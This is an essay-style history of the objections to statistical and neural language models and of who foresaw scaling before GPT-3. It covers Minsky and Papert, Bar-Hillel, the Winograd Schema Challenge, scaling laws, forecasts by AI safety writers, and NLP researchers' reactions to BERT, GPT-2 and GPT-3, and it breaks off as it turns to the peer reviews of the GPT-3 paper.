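Neural networks don't depend on counting word sequences, but they had a poor reputation for other reasons. In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT analysed networks like Rosenblatt's, in which a single layer of units examines a picture and a final unit adds up their weighted signals. The best-known limit of such a final unit concerns "exclusive or", the rule that the answer is yes if exactly one of two inputs is on. Suppose the unit gives the inputs weights a and b and answers yes if the total exceeds a threshold t:

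1. With both inputs off, the total is 0 and the answer must be no, so t is at least 0.
2. With only the first input on, the answer must be yes, so a is greater than t. For the same reason, b is greater than t.
3. With both inputs on, the total is a + b, which is greater than 2t and therefore greater than t. The unit answers yes, which is wrong.

Training cannot help, because no suitable weights exist. Minsky and Papert proved more general results of the same kind. Telling whether a picture contains an odd number of black dots requires at least one first-layer unit that takes input from the whole picture. Telling whether a figure is all in one piece requires units that take input from more and more points as the picture gets larger.

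These proofs don't cover networks with extra layers of adjustable units. One extra layer is enough to compute "exclusive or". One unit in that layer turns on when at least one input is on, another turns on when both are, and the final unit turns on when the first is on and the second is off. Minsky and Papert knew that such networks could compute more, but nobody had a good way to train the units in between. They reported an "intuitive judgment" that the extension to many layers was "sterile", and called confirming or rejecting this an important research problem. Later accounts often present the book as a proof that neural networks in general can't learn even "exclusive or". Interest in neural networks declined in the 1970s, though historians disagree about how much the book contributed.

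David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed in 1986 that back-propagation, a method for working out how much each parameter contributed to an error, could train the units between a network's input and output. Engineers still use it to train language models. In a new edition of their book in 1988, Minsky and Papert doubted that success on small problems would carry over to large ones. The doubt was reasonable at the time and bears directly on the scaling claim, but their theorems did not support it, and only experiments with larger networks could settle it.

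The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn objected to multilayer networks in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). They observed that anyone who can understand "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John", and called this property of thought systematicity. Systematicity is easy to explain if the mind builds thoughts from parts according to rules, as a grammar builds sentences, because both thoughts need the same parts and the same rule. But in a network, one unit could stand for the first thought and an unconnected unit for the second, so training might produce either without the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that a network must either implement a system of structured symbols, in which case the symbols would explain systematicity, or leave systematicity unexplained.

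Taken as a forecast, Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument suggests that a network without built-in grammar would learn to say one sentence but not its obvious variants. Experiments in 2018 found such gaps in small networks. But they conceded that a network could be systematic, and objected only that the theory didn't require it to be. In ordinary text, the same nouns appear before and after the same verbs millions of times, so a network that treats those nouns alike in both positions will predict better. Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument could be right about how to explain human thought without showing that a network trained on enough text will have these gaps.

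### Knowledge that writers leave out

The Israeli philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had worked on machine translation since the early 1950s, and by 1960 he thought full automation was hopeless. In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, Bar-Hillel (1960) used a story about a boy who finds his lost toy box: "The box was in the pen." A pen can be a writing tool or an enclosure for small children, and most languages use different words for the two. Any reader picks the enclosure, because toy boxes are bigger than writing pens and smaller than playpens. Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would enable a computer to do the same.

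Warren Weaver, an American mathematician who helped start research on machine translation, had suggested in 1949 that a machine could settle the meaning of a word from enough of the words around it. Bar-Hillel replied that this works only for intelligent readers, who bring their own knowledge to the text. When colleagues asked why a machine couldn't be given this knowledge too, he answered that it would need a universal encyclopaedia, an idea he called "utterly chimerical". He argued that what people know is in a sense infinite, since anyone who knows that there are eight chairs in a room also knows that there are more than five, fewer than nine and so on. People infer such facts when they need them, and nobody had a serious proposal for making a machine do so.

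He also warned against being impressed by partial success. A 20-word Russian sentence might start with tens of thousands of possible renderings. If a program leaves only four ambiguous words with three renderings each, 81 combinations remain, and the job looks almost finished. Bar-Hillel expected the remainder to take many times the effort already spent, and a few per cent never to be solved. He attached the argument to *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (Bar-Hillel, 1960), a survey of the field that also criticises the "overestimation of statistics".

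Bar-Hillel (1962) explicitly predicted that fully automatic translation, even of scientific texts, would "never approach" the quality of qualified human translators. He said that a small but apparently growing minority agreed with him. Oettinger (1963), a machine translation researcher, accepted the main outlines of his critique and thought it too well known to repeat.

Jelinek's group met this opinion 25 years later, when it submitted a 1988 conference paper on translating between French and English using statistics from Canadian parliamentary debates, which exist in both languages. Members of the group later made a review of the paper public. The reviewer wrote that the field had recognised by 1950 that Weaver's statistical approach was mistaken, and added, "The crude force of computers is not science." The conference published the paper anyway, and statistical translation became the standard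 method during the 2000s.

Bar-Hillel's prediction about quality has failed at least for some kinds of text. In 2018 researchers at Microsoft claimed that their system matched human translators on Chinese news. Others objected that the judges had seen single sentences, and found that judges who saw whole documents preferred the human versions. Both sides nevertheless took for granted that the machine had come close. Bar-Hillel was right that a good translator needs to know about the world. But he considered only a machine to which people supply the facts, and never showed that a machine couldn't pick them up by reading. (In 2020, a thought experiment about an octopus revived the claim that text alone can't supply meaning.)

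The American AI researcher Douglas Lenat agreed that machines need such an encyclopaedia, and in 1984 he started the Cyc project at a research consortium in Austin, Texas, to write one. His staff entered everyday facts and rules in a logical language that let a program draw conclusions from them. To interpret Bar-Hillel's sentence, for example, Cyc would need a rule that things fit only inside larger things, along with the usual sizes of toy boxes and both kinds of pen. Writers seldom state such facts because every reader knows them, so Lenat thought people had to enter them by hand. He expected the program to contain enough knowledge by the mid-1990s to learn most of the rest by reading.

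In 1995 Lenat reported that about a hundred person-years of work had produced around a million of these rules, or roughly 40 per person per working day. The planned switch to reading didn't happen on schedule, and Cyc's staff kept adding rules by hand for decades. Cyc's slow progress shows how much labor the method took, though it doesn't prove that common sense can't be written down.

Alon Halevy, Norvig and Pereira, all at Google, recommended nearly the opposite in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009). They argued that speech recognition and translation had advanced further than other language tasks because people produce transcripts and translations anyway, so large training sets already existed. Simple models with a lot of data did better than elaborate models with less. They advised researchers to use methods that can learn from unlabelled text, since there is so much more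 of it. This advice is close to the scaling claim, and GPT-2 was later trained on unlabelled text. However, the models they discussed were mostly very large tables of words and phrases, and they expected improvement on particular tasks. They didn't predict that a single model would learn many tasks at once.

### The Winograd Schema Challenge

Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, proposed a test in 2010 that bears on almost all of these doubts. He named it after Terry Winograd, who had discussed a sentence about city councilmen refusing demonstrators a permit "because they feared violence". If "feared" becomes "advocated", the word "they" refers to the demonstrators and no longer to the councilmen. Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, in *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (2012), give a simpler example, in which the program has to say what "it" refers to:

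- "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too **big**." Here "it" means the trophy.
- "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too **small**." Now "it" means the suitcase.

A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ by a word or two, where the difference changes which of two nouns a pronoun refers to. A test uses one sentence from each pair, chosen at random. A program that always picks the noun nearest to the pronoun will be right about one sentence in each pair and wrong about the other, so its expected score is 50%. The same is true of any trick that ignores the words that change.

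A program might still find clues in that word, so the designers excluded pairs it could solve by word association. They rejected a sentence about women who stopped taking pills because they were "pregnant" or "carcinogenic", since only women can be pregnant and only pills can be carcinogenic. They also rejected a sentence about a racecar that passed a school bus because it was going so "fast", since "racecar" and "fast" often occur together. Replacing the racecar with a delivery truck solved the problem. They wanted the questions to be "Google-proof", meaning no obvious statistical test on a large collection of text would reliably give the answers.

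Levesque and colleagues believed that representing knowledge by hand, as Cyc did, was still the most likely route to success. They thought it "wildly implausible" that statistical properties of the words "feared" and "advocated" could reverse the answer in Winograd's example. They accepted that they might be wrong, and wrote that if statistics over large collections of text worked better, "so be it". But they also thought that a program using statistics alone, without world knowledge or anything like reasoning, would violate the spirit of the test. They gave no date, but their expectation about methods was specific enough that it could be proved wrong.

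The only formal contest took place in 2016, with six entries. The first round used 60 pronoun questions, mostly from books. Such questions were easier to collect than schemas and didn't come in pairs. The best program got 58% right. The organisers awarded no prizes and cancelled the second round, which would have used actual schemas, according to their web page, NYU's *The Winograd Schema Challenge*. Most of the other entrants had given their programs only the knowledge needed for the published examples, and these programs did no better than chance on new ones.

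Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, collected the results of later systems. The scores below are all for the same 273 sentences:

| Published | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Winner of the 2016 contest, a neural network trained partly on pairs of causes and effects | 52.8% |
| 2018 | Hand-written rules that search the web for relevant knowledge | 57.1% |
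| 2018 | Language models built for the task | 63.7% |
| February 2019 | GPT-2, without fine-tuning | 70.7% |
| May 2019 | BERT, fine-tuned on other pronoun problems | 72.5% |
| November 2019 | RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, fine-tuned on thousands of similar problems | 90.1% |
| 2020 | GPT-3, without fine-tuning | 88.3% |

People scored 92.1% in a study that used 143 of the schemas.

A language model can take the test without modification. An engineer replaces "it" with "the trophy" in one copy of the sentence and with "the suitcase" in another, and the model calculates which version is more probable. Chomsky had called the probability of a sentence useless, but here it helped to solve a problem that seemed to require everyday knowledge about sizes and containers, as Bar-Hillel's sentence about the pen does.

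The logical approach did well only when people did part of the work. One reasoning program correctly answered 84.2% of a slightly larger set of questions when researchers translated the sentences into logic and supplied the background knowledge by hand. It answered fewer than half when another program analysed the sentences. The reasoning worked fairly well, but nobody had an automatic way to supply the translations and background knowledge.

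Some of the language models' success came from fine-tuning on similar problems. BERT scored only 60.3% without fine-tuning. RoBERTa was fine-tuned on WinoGrande, about 44,000 problems that paid online workers had written in imitation of the schemas. GPT-3 was not fine-tuned on such problems, but the schemas had been online for years, and Brown and colleagues found 132 of them in its training text. They also reported that its score fell by only 2.6 points on sentences without detected overlap, so memorisation probably explains little of the result.

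Word association explains even less. Other researchers found that 37 of the 273 sentences could be solved by simple word associations, though the designers had tried to prevent this. In one, a tree crashes through a roof, and "repaired" is more closely associated with roofs than with trees. But a program that got all 37 right and guessed the others would score only about 57%. A 2021 analysis by Yanai Elazar and colleagues gives a stronger reason to doubt the models' high scores. They attributed the scores to lenient scoring, leftover clues in the sentences and knowledge leaking from large training sets, and models did significantly worse once they corrected for these. However, they studied models with task-specific training, so their results don't settle how much a model like GPT-3 learned from prediction alone.

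Kocijan and colleagues, who include two of the test's original designers, admit that language models became very good at working out what pronouns refer to, "in contrast to our expectations and predictions", but deny that this shows common sense. They think the designers wrongly assumed that a machine must solve these problems the way people seem to. The test also covers only a small part of common sense, with almost nothing on ethics, what people believe about each other's beliefs, or crafts such as knitting. Models that choose the right answer often can't pick out the right explanation for it, and large language models made elementary mistakes elsewhere. Kocijan and colleagues now doubt that any set of short questions of one type could measure common sense, and suggest tasks such as answering open questions about a long document.

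Some people had made the same point before any program passed, which weakens the charge of moving the goalposts. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned Davis in February 2011 that the challenge would lead clever engineers to find brute-force tricks for this one kind of sentence without working on understanding. Kocijan and colleagues say he was right. His warning fits RoBERTa, which learned from thousands of imitation schemas. It fits GPT-3 much less well, because OpenAI trained it to predict text in general and did not design it to resolve pronouns.

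## Who bet on larger models before GPT-3, and what did they predict?

Before GPT-3, a small group at OpenAI bet most clearly on larger models. They expected a bigger network trained on more text to have a lower loss and to do better on language tasks in general, and they were right. But they didn't predict which tasks it would learn. AI safety researchers had spent years thinking about general AI, but most had imagined a different kind of machine.

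The OpenAI group's view is now known as the scaling hypothesis. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the independent writer Gwern Branwen (a pen name) distinguishes two versions of it. The strong version is that once engineers have a network design that works at any size, training ever larger copies on enough data will produce ever more sophisticated behaviour. The weak version, which Gwern attributes to Google's AI company DeepMind, is that researchers must first invent the right algorithm for each part of intelligence, and can then make each part bigger. Gwern wrote the essay in response to GPT-3 and has revised it since, so evidence of foresight has to come from earlier documents.

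### What researchers wrote from 2014 to 2019

In 2011, Ilya Sutskever tentatively suggested that a much larger network might do better. He was far bolder in a December 2014 conference talk on translation, where he claimed on a slide that a very big neural network trained on a large dataset was guaranteed to succeed. The slide shows that he made the scaling claim at the time, although he didn't define success. He wasn't making a claim about learning from plain text, because his network learned from pairs of sentences that people had already translated.

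In a later remark that Gwern quotes, Sutskever recalls that the ideas for deep learning already existed, but that the field lacked labelled data, computing power and the conviction that combining them would work. This recollection flatters him, so the 2014 slide is better evidence that he had the conviction at the time.

Dario Amodei, who later ran research at OpenAI and then co-founded Anthropic, came to the subject through speech recognition at the Chinese company Baidu. He worked there on Deep Speech 2, whose error rate fell steadily as it trained on more recordings. In May 2018 he and Danny Hernandez published *AI and Compute* on OpenAI's website. They estimated that the computing power used in the largest training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold since 2012, and thought it worth preparing for systems far beyond those of the day. Amodei has since said that he wrote an internal document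 in about 2017 arguing that computing power and data matter much more than clever methods, and that Sutskever told him the models "just want to learn". Both stories fit what he published in 2018, but outsiders can't verify them.

The most careful measurements before 2020 came from Baidu, Amodei's former employer. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues trained networks on portions of the same dataset, roughly doubling the amount each time, and looked for the best network size at each step. In all four fields they tried, the error followed a power law, meaning that each doubling of the data multiplied the error by about the same factor. Their published exponents imply that one doubling reduced the error by about 19% in speech and image recognition, 8% in translation and 4% in predicting the next word. At that rate, halving the error in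 next-word prediction would take almost 40,000 times as much data.

They also compared network designs and found that two quite different types of language model improved at practically the same rate. A better design lowered the whole error curve without making it steeper. They concluded that simply enlarging the training data and the model was likely to improve accuracy predictably in many applications. They expected the curves to flatten eventually, since some errors are unavoidable, but hadn't seen this happen on any real task.

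This is a strong, quantitative form of the scaling claim, published two and a half years before GPT-3. However, Hestness and colleagues described language models as useful components for speech recognition and translation. They measured each network only on the task it was trained for, so the paper gave readers no reason to expect that a model trained to predict words would start translating. The small exponent may even have discouraged readers, since it made better language models look very expensive.

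Evidence for the text claim came from OpenAI. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a network for a month to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. They found that one of its 4,096 internal units tracked whether a review was favourable. A classifier using only this unit labelled film reviews correctly 92.3% of the time, compared with 92.9% for one using all the units. When the researchers fixed this unit at a positive value, the network wrote favourable reviews.

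Nobody had labelled the training reviews as favourable or unfavourable, but the network learned the distinction because it helps to predict what a reviewer will write next. Still, the researchers had chosen product reviews because they were looking for sentiment. The method did much worse at judging whether two sentences from picture captions had similar meanings. On reviews of businesses, accuracy rose by little more than one percentage point as the number of labelled examples grew 10,000-fold. The researchers called this "capacity ceiling" a stumbling block for scaling.

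OpenAI was more confident when it announced the first GPT in June 2018. It had used only a few thousand books and a single machine with eight graphics processors, so it expected more data and computing power to bring significant improvement. For GPT-2, Radford and colleagues trained four models of different sizes and reported how each performed. In one test, LAMBADA, the model must predict the last word of a passage, a word people can guess only if they have read the whole passage. The smallest model, with 117 million parameters, got 46% right, and the larger ones got 55%, 60% and 63%. Even the largest hadn't learned all it could from its training text. Readers could infer that a bigger model would do better, but not how much better.

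### Sutton's "bitter lesson"

A month after GPT-2, Richard Sutton, a computer scientist known for his work on learning from rewards, published *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short essay that people now often cite as a prediction of large language models. He argued that AI researchers keep building their own knowledge into programs, that this helps for a while, and that general methods using more computing power eventually work better. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. The program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, for instance, relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Sutton thought search and learning were the two methods that could keep improving as computers became cheaper.

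Richard Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" supports the learnability claim and a general version of the scaling claim, but it doesn't discuss language models or text as a route to general ability. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton doubted that language models were an example of the bitter lesson, because they learn by imitating people and not from their own experience. He doesn't claim to have predicted them, so he shouldn't be counted among those who did.

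The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within a week in *A Better Lesson* (2019), objecting that successful systems still depended on human ingenuity, which had merely moved to designing the network and preparing the data. Image networks, for example, work well partly because their designers built in the assumption that a cat is still a cat when it moves across the picture. He also thought that computing power would become harder to obtain as progress in chips slowed. The first objection applies less to transformers, which assume little about language, although people still do a lot of work to select their training text. In the second, Brooks underestimated how much companies would spend. Gwern cites an estimate that GPT-3 cost about 5 million dollars to train, a lot for a university laboratory but little for a large technology company.

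### A formula for the loss

In January 2020, four months before the GPT-3 paper, OpenAI researchers published the most precise prediction of the period. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters and measured their loss on web text. They found that they could describe the effect of size by

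L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

where L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (leaving out those that only store the vocabulary), and N_c is a constant of about 8.8 × 10^13. Doubling the size multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95. The step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 works out as follows:

1. GPT-3 has 175 / 1.5 ≈ 117 times as many parameters.
2. The loss should therefore be 117^−0.076 ≈ 0.70 times as large.
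3. The formula gives a loss of 2.30 for GPT-2, so it predicts about 1.60 for GPT-3.

A model with a loss of 2.30 typically gives the correct next token a probability of 10%, and one with a loss of 1.60 gives it about 20%. So the formula implied that making a model more than a hundred times larger would roughly double the probability it gave the correct token.

The formula assumes that size is the only limit, so the model must have plenty of text and train until its loss stops falling. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that the best use of a fixed amount of computing power is to stop earlier, when the loss is about 10% above its final value. For GPT-3 this would be about 1.76, and their separate formula for computing power gives the same figure. The actual loss was about 1.73, according to Gwern's calculation from the curve in the GPT-3 paper. The close match is partly luck, because GPT-3 was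 trained on a different mixture of text, but it's still a good forecast for a model over a hundred times larger than any they had measured.

The ten researchers who published the formula also co-wrote the GPT-3 paper, so they were testing their own forecast. The formula can't hold forever, because it implies that a large enough model would have a loss of almost zero, and nobody can predict text perfectly. Their equations began to contradict one another at around a trillion parameters and 10,000 petaflop/s-days of computing. (One petaflop/s-day is a day's work for a machine doing 10^15 operations per second.) They expected the trends to break down at or before that point, though they thought their estimate of it might be off by a factor of ten in either direction. Training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, so it could already have been too large for the formula to work.

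Based on their results, Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most additional computing power on larger models. This advice has held up less well than the forecast. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) links it to very large models such as GPT-3.

Kaplan and colleagues had advised using ten times the computing power to train a model 5.5 times larger on 1.8 times as much text. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022), a DeepMind paper usually called Chinchilla after its model, showed that this advice was wrong. After training more than 400 models, the DeepMind team concluded that model size and the amount of text should grow equally, by a factor of about 3.2 each.

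The error came partly from the learning rate, which sets how much each correction changes the parameters. Engineers gradually reduce it on a schedule, which works best if it ends when the training text runs out. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for all their models and measured the loss partway through. This made training on less text look less effective than it was, which contributed to their conclusion that model size should grow faster than the amount of text. Many of their models were also very small.

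Hoffmann and colleagues tested their conclusion with two models that took about the same computing power to train. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla did better on a large range of tasks. At its ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a model the size of GPT-3 should have been trained on about 3.5 trillion tokens, but OpenAI used 300 billion. Scaling had worked even though its backers put too much emphasis on model size and too little on training data.

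Hoffmann and colleagues also changed the formula to

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where D is the number of training tokens and the other letters are constants. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. OpenAI used a similar constant for GPT-3's successor. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), it accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power.

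### What a lower loss doesn't reveal

None of these formulas predicts which tasks a model will be able to do. Gwern gives the example "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things". A model that always gets such pronouns right is obviously better than one that picks "he" or "she" at random, but Gwern estimates that the difference in loss is less than 0.02 bits per character. Keeping track of who is alive in a story, or knowing whether ice cream melts in a freezer, also makes very little difference to the average loss, so a model can gain an important ability while its loss barely changes.

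Kaplan and colleagues wrote that smooth improvement in the loss might hide what look like qualitative changes in ability, and that researchers still had to find out whether a lower loss would mean better performance on useful tasks.

The GPT-3 team tested whether a larger model would be better at learning a task from a few examples in its prompt. This method, few-shot prompting, was not promising when they started, since GPT-2 had scored more than 35 points below the best systems on questions about a passage. Brown and colleagues argued that loss falls smoothly as models grow, and that a model must store many skills in its parameters to learn from a prompt. They therefore thought it "plausible" that this ability would also improve strongly with size. They presented this as a hypothesis and gave no probability or predicted scores.

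The results supported the hypothesis. Average scores across 42 benchmarks rose with model size, and they rose faster when the prompt contained examples. GPT-3 could do three-digit arithmetic and use a made-up word after seeing its definition once. It still struggled with some reading tests and with judging whether one sentence follows from another. The researchers had hoped for roughly these results, and OpenAI had paid for the experiment. But they published the hypothesis together with the results, so nobody can tell how confident they had been.

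GPT-3 surprised Gwern, even though he had followed the scaling research closely. He had expected improvement to slow down by about 100 billion parameters. He writes that he knows of nobody who predicted quantitatively that GPT-3's gains would come at the scale they did. That is right about its new abilities, though Kaplan and colleagues had predicted its loss quite well. He also writes that GPT-3 roughly halved GPT-2's loss, from 3.3 to 1.73, but he seems to have compared a figure in bits with one in natural-logarithm units. In the same units, the loss fell by about a quarter, from 2.3 to 1.73, so the new abilities came with an even smaller change in loss than he thought.

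His predictions about other companies did worse. He thought it unlikely that many organisations would change their approach because of GPT-3, let alone start an arms race. By March 2022 there were at least three larger models from other companies, including DeepMind's Gopher. (Language researchers' reactions to GPT-2 and GPT-3 were much more divided.)

### AI safety writers

People who worried about the dangers of advanced AI took general AI seriously when most researchers didn't. One of them, Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, was mostly concerned in *Superintelligence* (2014) with an agent that had a fixed goal and could improve its own design. In his best-known example, a machine with the goal of making paperclips turns the Earth into paperclips. He expected learning to be central to such a machine, but didn't suggest that it would learn mainly by predicting text.

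Bostrom made one claim that can be checked against language models. He wrote that an AI able to understand language as well as an adult would probably be able to do everything else a human mind can do, or be very close to it. Language models became fluent years before they could do many other things people can do. This counts against his claim, unless the fluent models didn't understand language as well as adults do. In interviews since ChatGPT, Bostrom has said he is surprised by how human-like these systems are.

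Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote in the early 2000s about "seed AI", a program that would understand its own code well enough to rewrite it. In 2008 he criticised the argument that neural networks must work because brains are made of neurons. The argument is weak, as he said, but neural networks worked anyway. In March 2023 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that GPT-4 was "a bit smarter than I thought this technology was going to scale to".

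Yudkowsky was more sceptical than most that anyone could make such forecasts. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), he described asking a panel of AI experts to name the least impressive thing they were confident nobody could do within two years. One said programs would not reach 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas. The expert was narrowly right, since RoBERTa passed 90% in November 2019.

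Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (January 2019) that general AI would more likely consist of many services, each developed for a limited task, than of a single powerful agent. Some of these services would develop new ones. GPT-2, which appeared a month later, was a single model that attempted translation, summarisation and question answering. In a 2023 retrospective, Drexler maintained that his abstract description of AI development fitted reality quite well, but admitted that language models had diverged far from anything he had anticipated. His defence has some merit, since companies do use these models for separate, limited tasks, but he had not expected one general model to underlie so many of them.

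Paul Christiano came closest to foreseeing what happened. In *Prosaic AI Alignment* (2016), he argued that people might build general AI without any fundamentally new understanding of intelligence, perhaps by training large neural networks with existing methods. He expected training by rewards to play a large part and didn't single out text. He presented this scaling claim as a possibility that safety researchers should prepare for. As part of that preparation, he then helped to develop the method of training models on people's judgements of their behaviour, which OpenAI later used for ChatGPT.

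Even so, Christiano underestimated some of what followed. In February 2022 he gave an 8% chance that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while Yudkowsky had said at least 16%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. One question can't settle who is the better forecaster, but both men had thought the result unlikely.

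Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried to put dates on AI progress using computing power. Kaplan and colleagues thanked both her and Christiano for discussions in January 2020, so some safety researchers knew about the scaling results early. Her draft report came out that September, after GPT-3. It dealt with "transformative AI", meaning AI with an effect on the world comparable to the Industrial Revolution, and her method was roughly this:

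1. Estimate how much computing the human brain does. Her central figure was about 10^15 operations per second.
2. Estimate how much computing it would take to train a neural network of comparable power, using what was known about how training needs grow with size.
3. Project the price of computing, improvements in algorithms and the amount that companies would spend, and find the year in which someone could afford the training.

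Her median was about 2050. The estimate depended heavily on how long a network must act before it gets feedback on how well it did. A next-word predictor gets feedback after every word, but a system learning to run research projects might have to wait weeks for each result, in which case it would need far more computing power to train.

Cotra had taken scaling more seriously in her report than almost any other forecaster of the time. Within two years, in August 2022, she moved her median forecast a decade earlier, to about 2040. This was three months before ChatGPT. She now thought training with quick feedback, as in next-word prediction, was more likely to be enough, and she cited surprisingly fast progress on some tasks. She had also lowered the bar somewhat, picturing AI that could automate AI research.

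## How did language researchers receive these models between 2017 and 2022?

Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language, mostly took up the new models quickly, and some found them astonishing. But many doubted that making the models larger would keep working, or that it counted as research. In mid-2022, a few months before ChatGPT, only 17% of the NLP researchers who answered a survey accepted a strong version of the claim that making models larger would keep working.

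The fullest account of these years is the oral history that Quanta Magazine compiled in 2025 from interviews with 19 current and former NLP researchers. They spoke more than two years after ChatGPT's release, so they knew which of their early reactions would look foolish. The editors may also have favored stories of sudden conversion. *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 26 NLP researchers between November 2022 and May 2023. These interviews were closer to the events, but ChatGPT came out while they were under way. Peer reviews and papers from the time were written without this hindsight, and in places they contradict what researchers later remembered.

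### The transformer

R. Thomas McCoy, now a linguist at Yale, told Quanta Magazine that his research team discussed transformers in the summer of 2017 and decided they were "clearly just a flash in the pan". Ellie Pavlick recalled that academics who heard about the transformer at a Google workshop mostly concluded that it was "all just hacks". Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford, said he overlooked the transformer paper. He still thinks it is so understated that hardly anyone could have guessed its effect from reading it.

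Ray Mooney, who ran a reading group at the University of Texas at Austin, found the paper interesting but saw no immediate breakthrough. He still thinks the transformer is conceptually the wrong model for processing language, but says he didn't realise what such a model could do after training on a lot of data. His doctoral student Nazneen Rajani, who was also in the group, remembers thinking that it looked like a turning point.

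The peer reviews from 2017 are much more positive than most of these memories. All three reviewers of the paper by Vaswani and colleagues were favourable. One called the work "already the talk of the community" and reported that many people were trying to replicate it. This reviewer had spent a lot of time reimplementing it for the review and expected improvements of this kind to affect NLP almost immediately. McCoy's memory may still be accurate, since translation researchers had an obvious use for a better translation system and his team may not have.

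However, the reviewers showed no sign of expecting a general-purpose system. They praised the transformer for training faster and translating better, and one wanted to see how it handled long sentences. None suggested training it on ordinary text to see what else it would learn.

### The rush to study BERT

Google's BERT changed what the field worked on within months of its release in October 2018. Google had published the model itself, so other researchers could fine-tune it for their own tasks. Julian Michael, then a doctoral student at the University of Washington, told Quanta Magazine that many projects were "dropped on the floor". Anna Rogers, then a postdoctoral researcher, remembers her group deciding it had to work on BERT because everyone else was. So many people studied how the model worked that this research became known as "BERTology".

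One person interviewed by Gururaja and colleagues compared this period to computer vision after 2012, when every other paper seemed to apply the same kind of network to a new dataset. Others spoke of a bandwagon and a land grab. They described a cycle in which researchers first apply a new method to every task they can find, then look for its flaws or for something better as the easy results run out. Most gave the first kind of work low status, although it attracts citations, and one joked that his own most cited papers were of this kind.

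Researchers who were enthusiastic about BERT didn't necessarily believe in scaling. Sam Bowman, then at New York University, checked the results submitted to a benchmark leaderboard and noticed that more and more of the good ones came from scaling up old or simple ideas. Michael saw the same trend and found it rather dull. As Bowman recalls it, most people assumed despite this trend that transformers wouldn't get much better than BERT without new breakthroughs. If he is right, the field had accepted pretraining on text as a useful technique but rejected the scaling claim.

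### GPT-2 and its staged release

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it released only the smallest version because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November. By then OpenAI reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

NLP researchers were used to downloading one another's models, and many objected when OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2. Anima Anandkumar, a machine-learning researcher at the California Institute of Technology and Nvidia, accused OpenAI of spreading fear and making its work impossible to reproduce. Others suspected a publicity stunt. Defenders replied that AI companies would eventually build something dangerous, and that it was sensible to practise caution before then. In August two recent graduates of Brown University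 released a full-size replica, which they said had taken about $50,000 of computing. Withholding GPT-2 had therefore delayed imitators by only a few months.

The dispute over whether OpenAI should publish GPT-2 is poor evidence of what researchers expected from language models. Someone who considered GPT-2 harmless might have thought the whole approach was weak, or only this particular model. Someone who wanted it published might have thought it was important. Critics and defenders were arguing mostly about openness and risk, and neither position implies a prediction about a model a hundred times larger.

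### First encounters with GPT-3

OpenAI never released GPT-3 for download. In June 2020 it began offering access through an API, an interface that lets a customer's program send text to the company's computers and receive the model's continuation. Only selected people could use it at first. Liam Dugan, a doctoral student at the University of Pennsylvania, told Quanta Magazine that access felt like having a secret, and that he could amaze people just by bringing them over to his laptop.

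Potts got access to GPT-3 through a member of his group and planned to give it logic questions that he expected it to fail, to show that it had merely memorised the things that impressed everyone else. After repeated attempts, he had to admit to the group that GPT-3 was "definitely much more than a party trick". This recollection is more informative than most because Potts had made a fairly specific prediction and it failed. But it is still a five-year-old memory, and the printed interview doesn't include the questions or GPT-3's answers.

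Chris Callison-Burch tried GPT-3 on the tasks his recent doctoral students had written their dissertations about, and it seemed to do many of them at the first attempt. He thought he could reproduce in a month what had taken a student five years, and describes the experience as a career crisis. In tests by Brown and colleagues, GPT-3 was only sometimes competitive with systems fine-tuned for one task, so his shock is easier to understand as a reaction to getting these results from a few lines of text instead of years spent building a specialized system.

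Other researchers remember both excitement and obvious faults. Yejin Choi, who studies common sense in machines, found about two thirds of GPT-3's common-sense knowledge good, compared with almost none of GPT-2's. Rajani was amazed that she could teach GPT-3 a new task in three or four lines, but when users asked whether women should be allowed to vote, it would answer no.

### Peer reviewers and a best-paper award

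The four reviews that the paper by Brown and colleagues received in 2020 show how differently experts could judge the same result before anyone knew its consequences. All four reviewers found something to praise:

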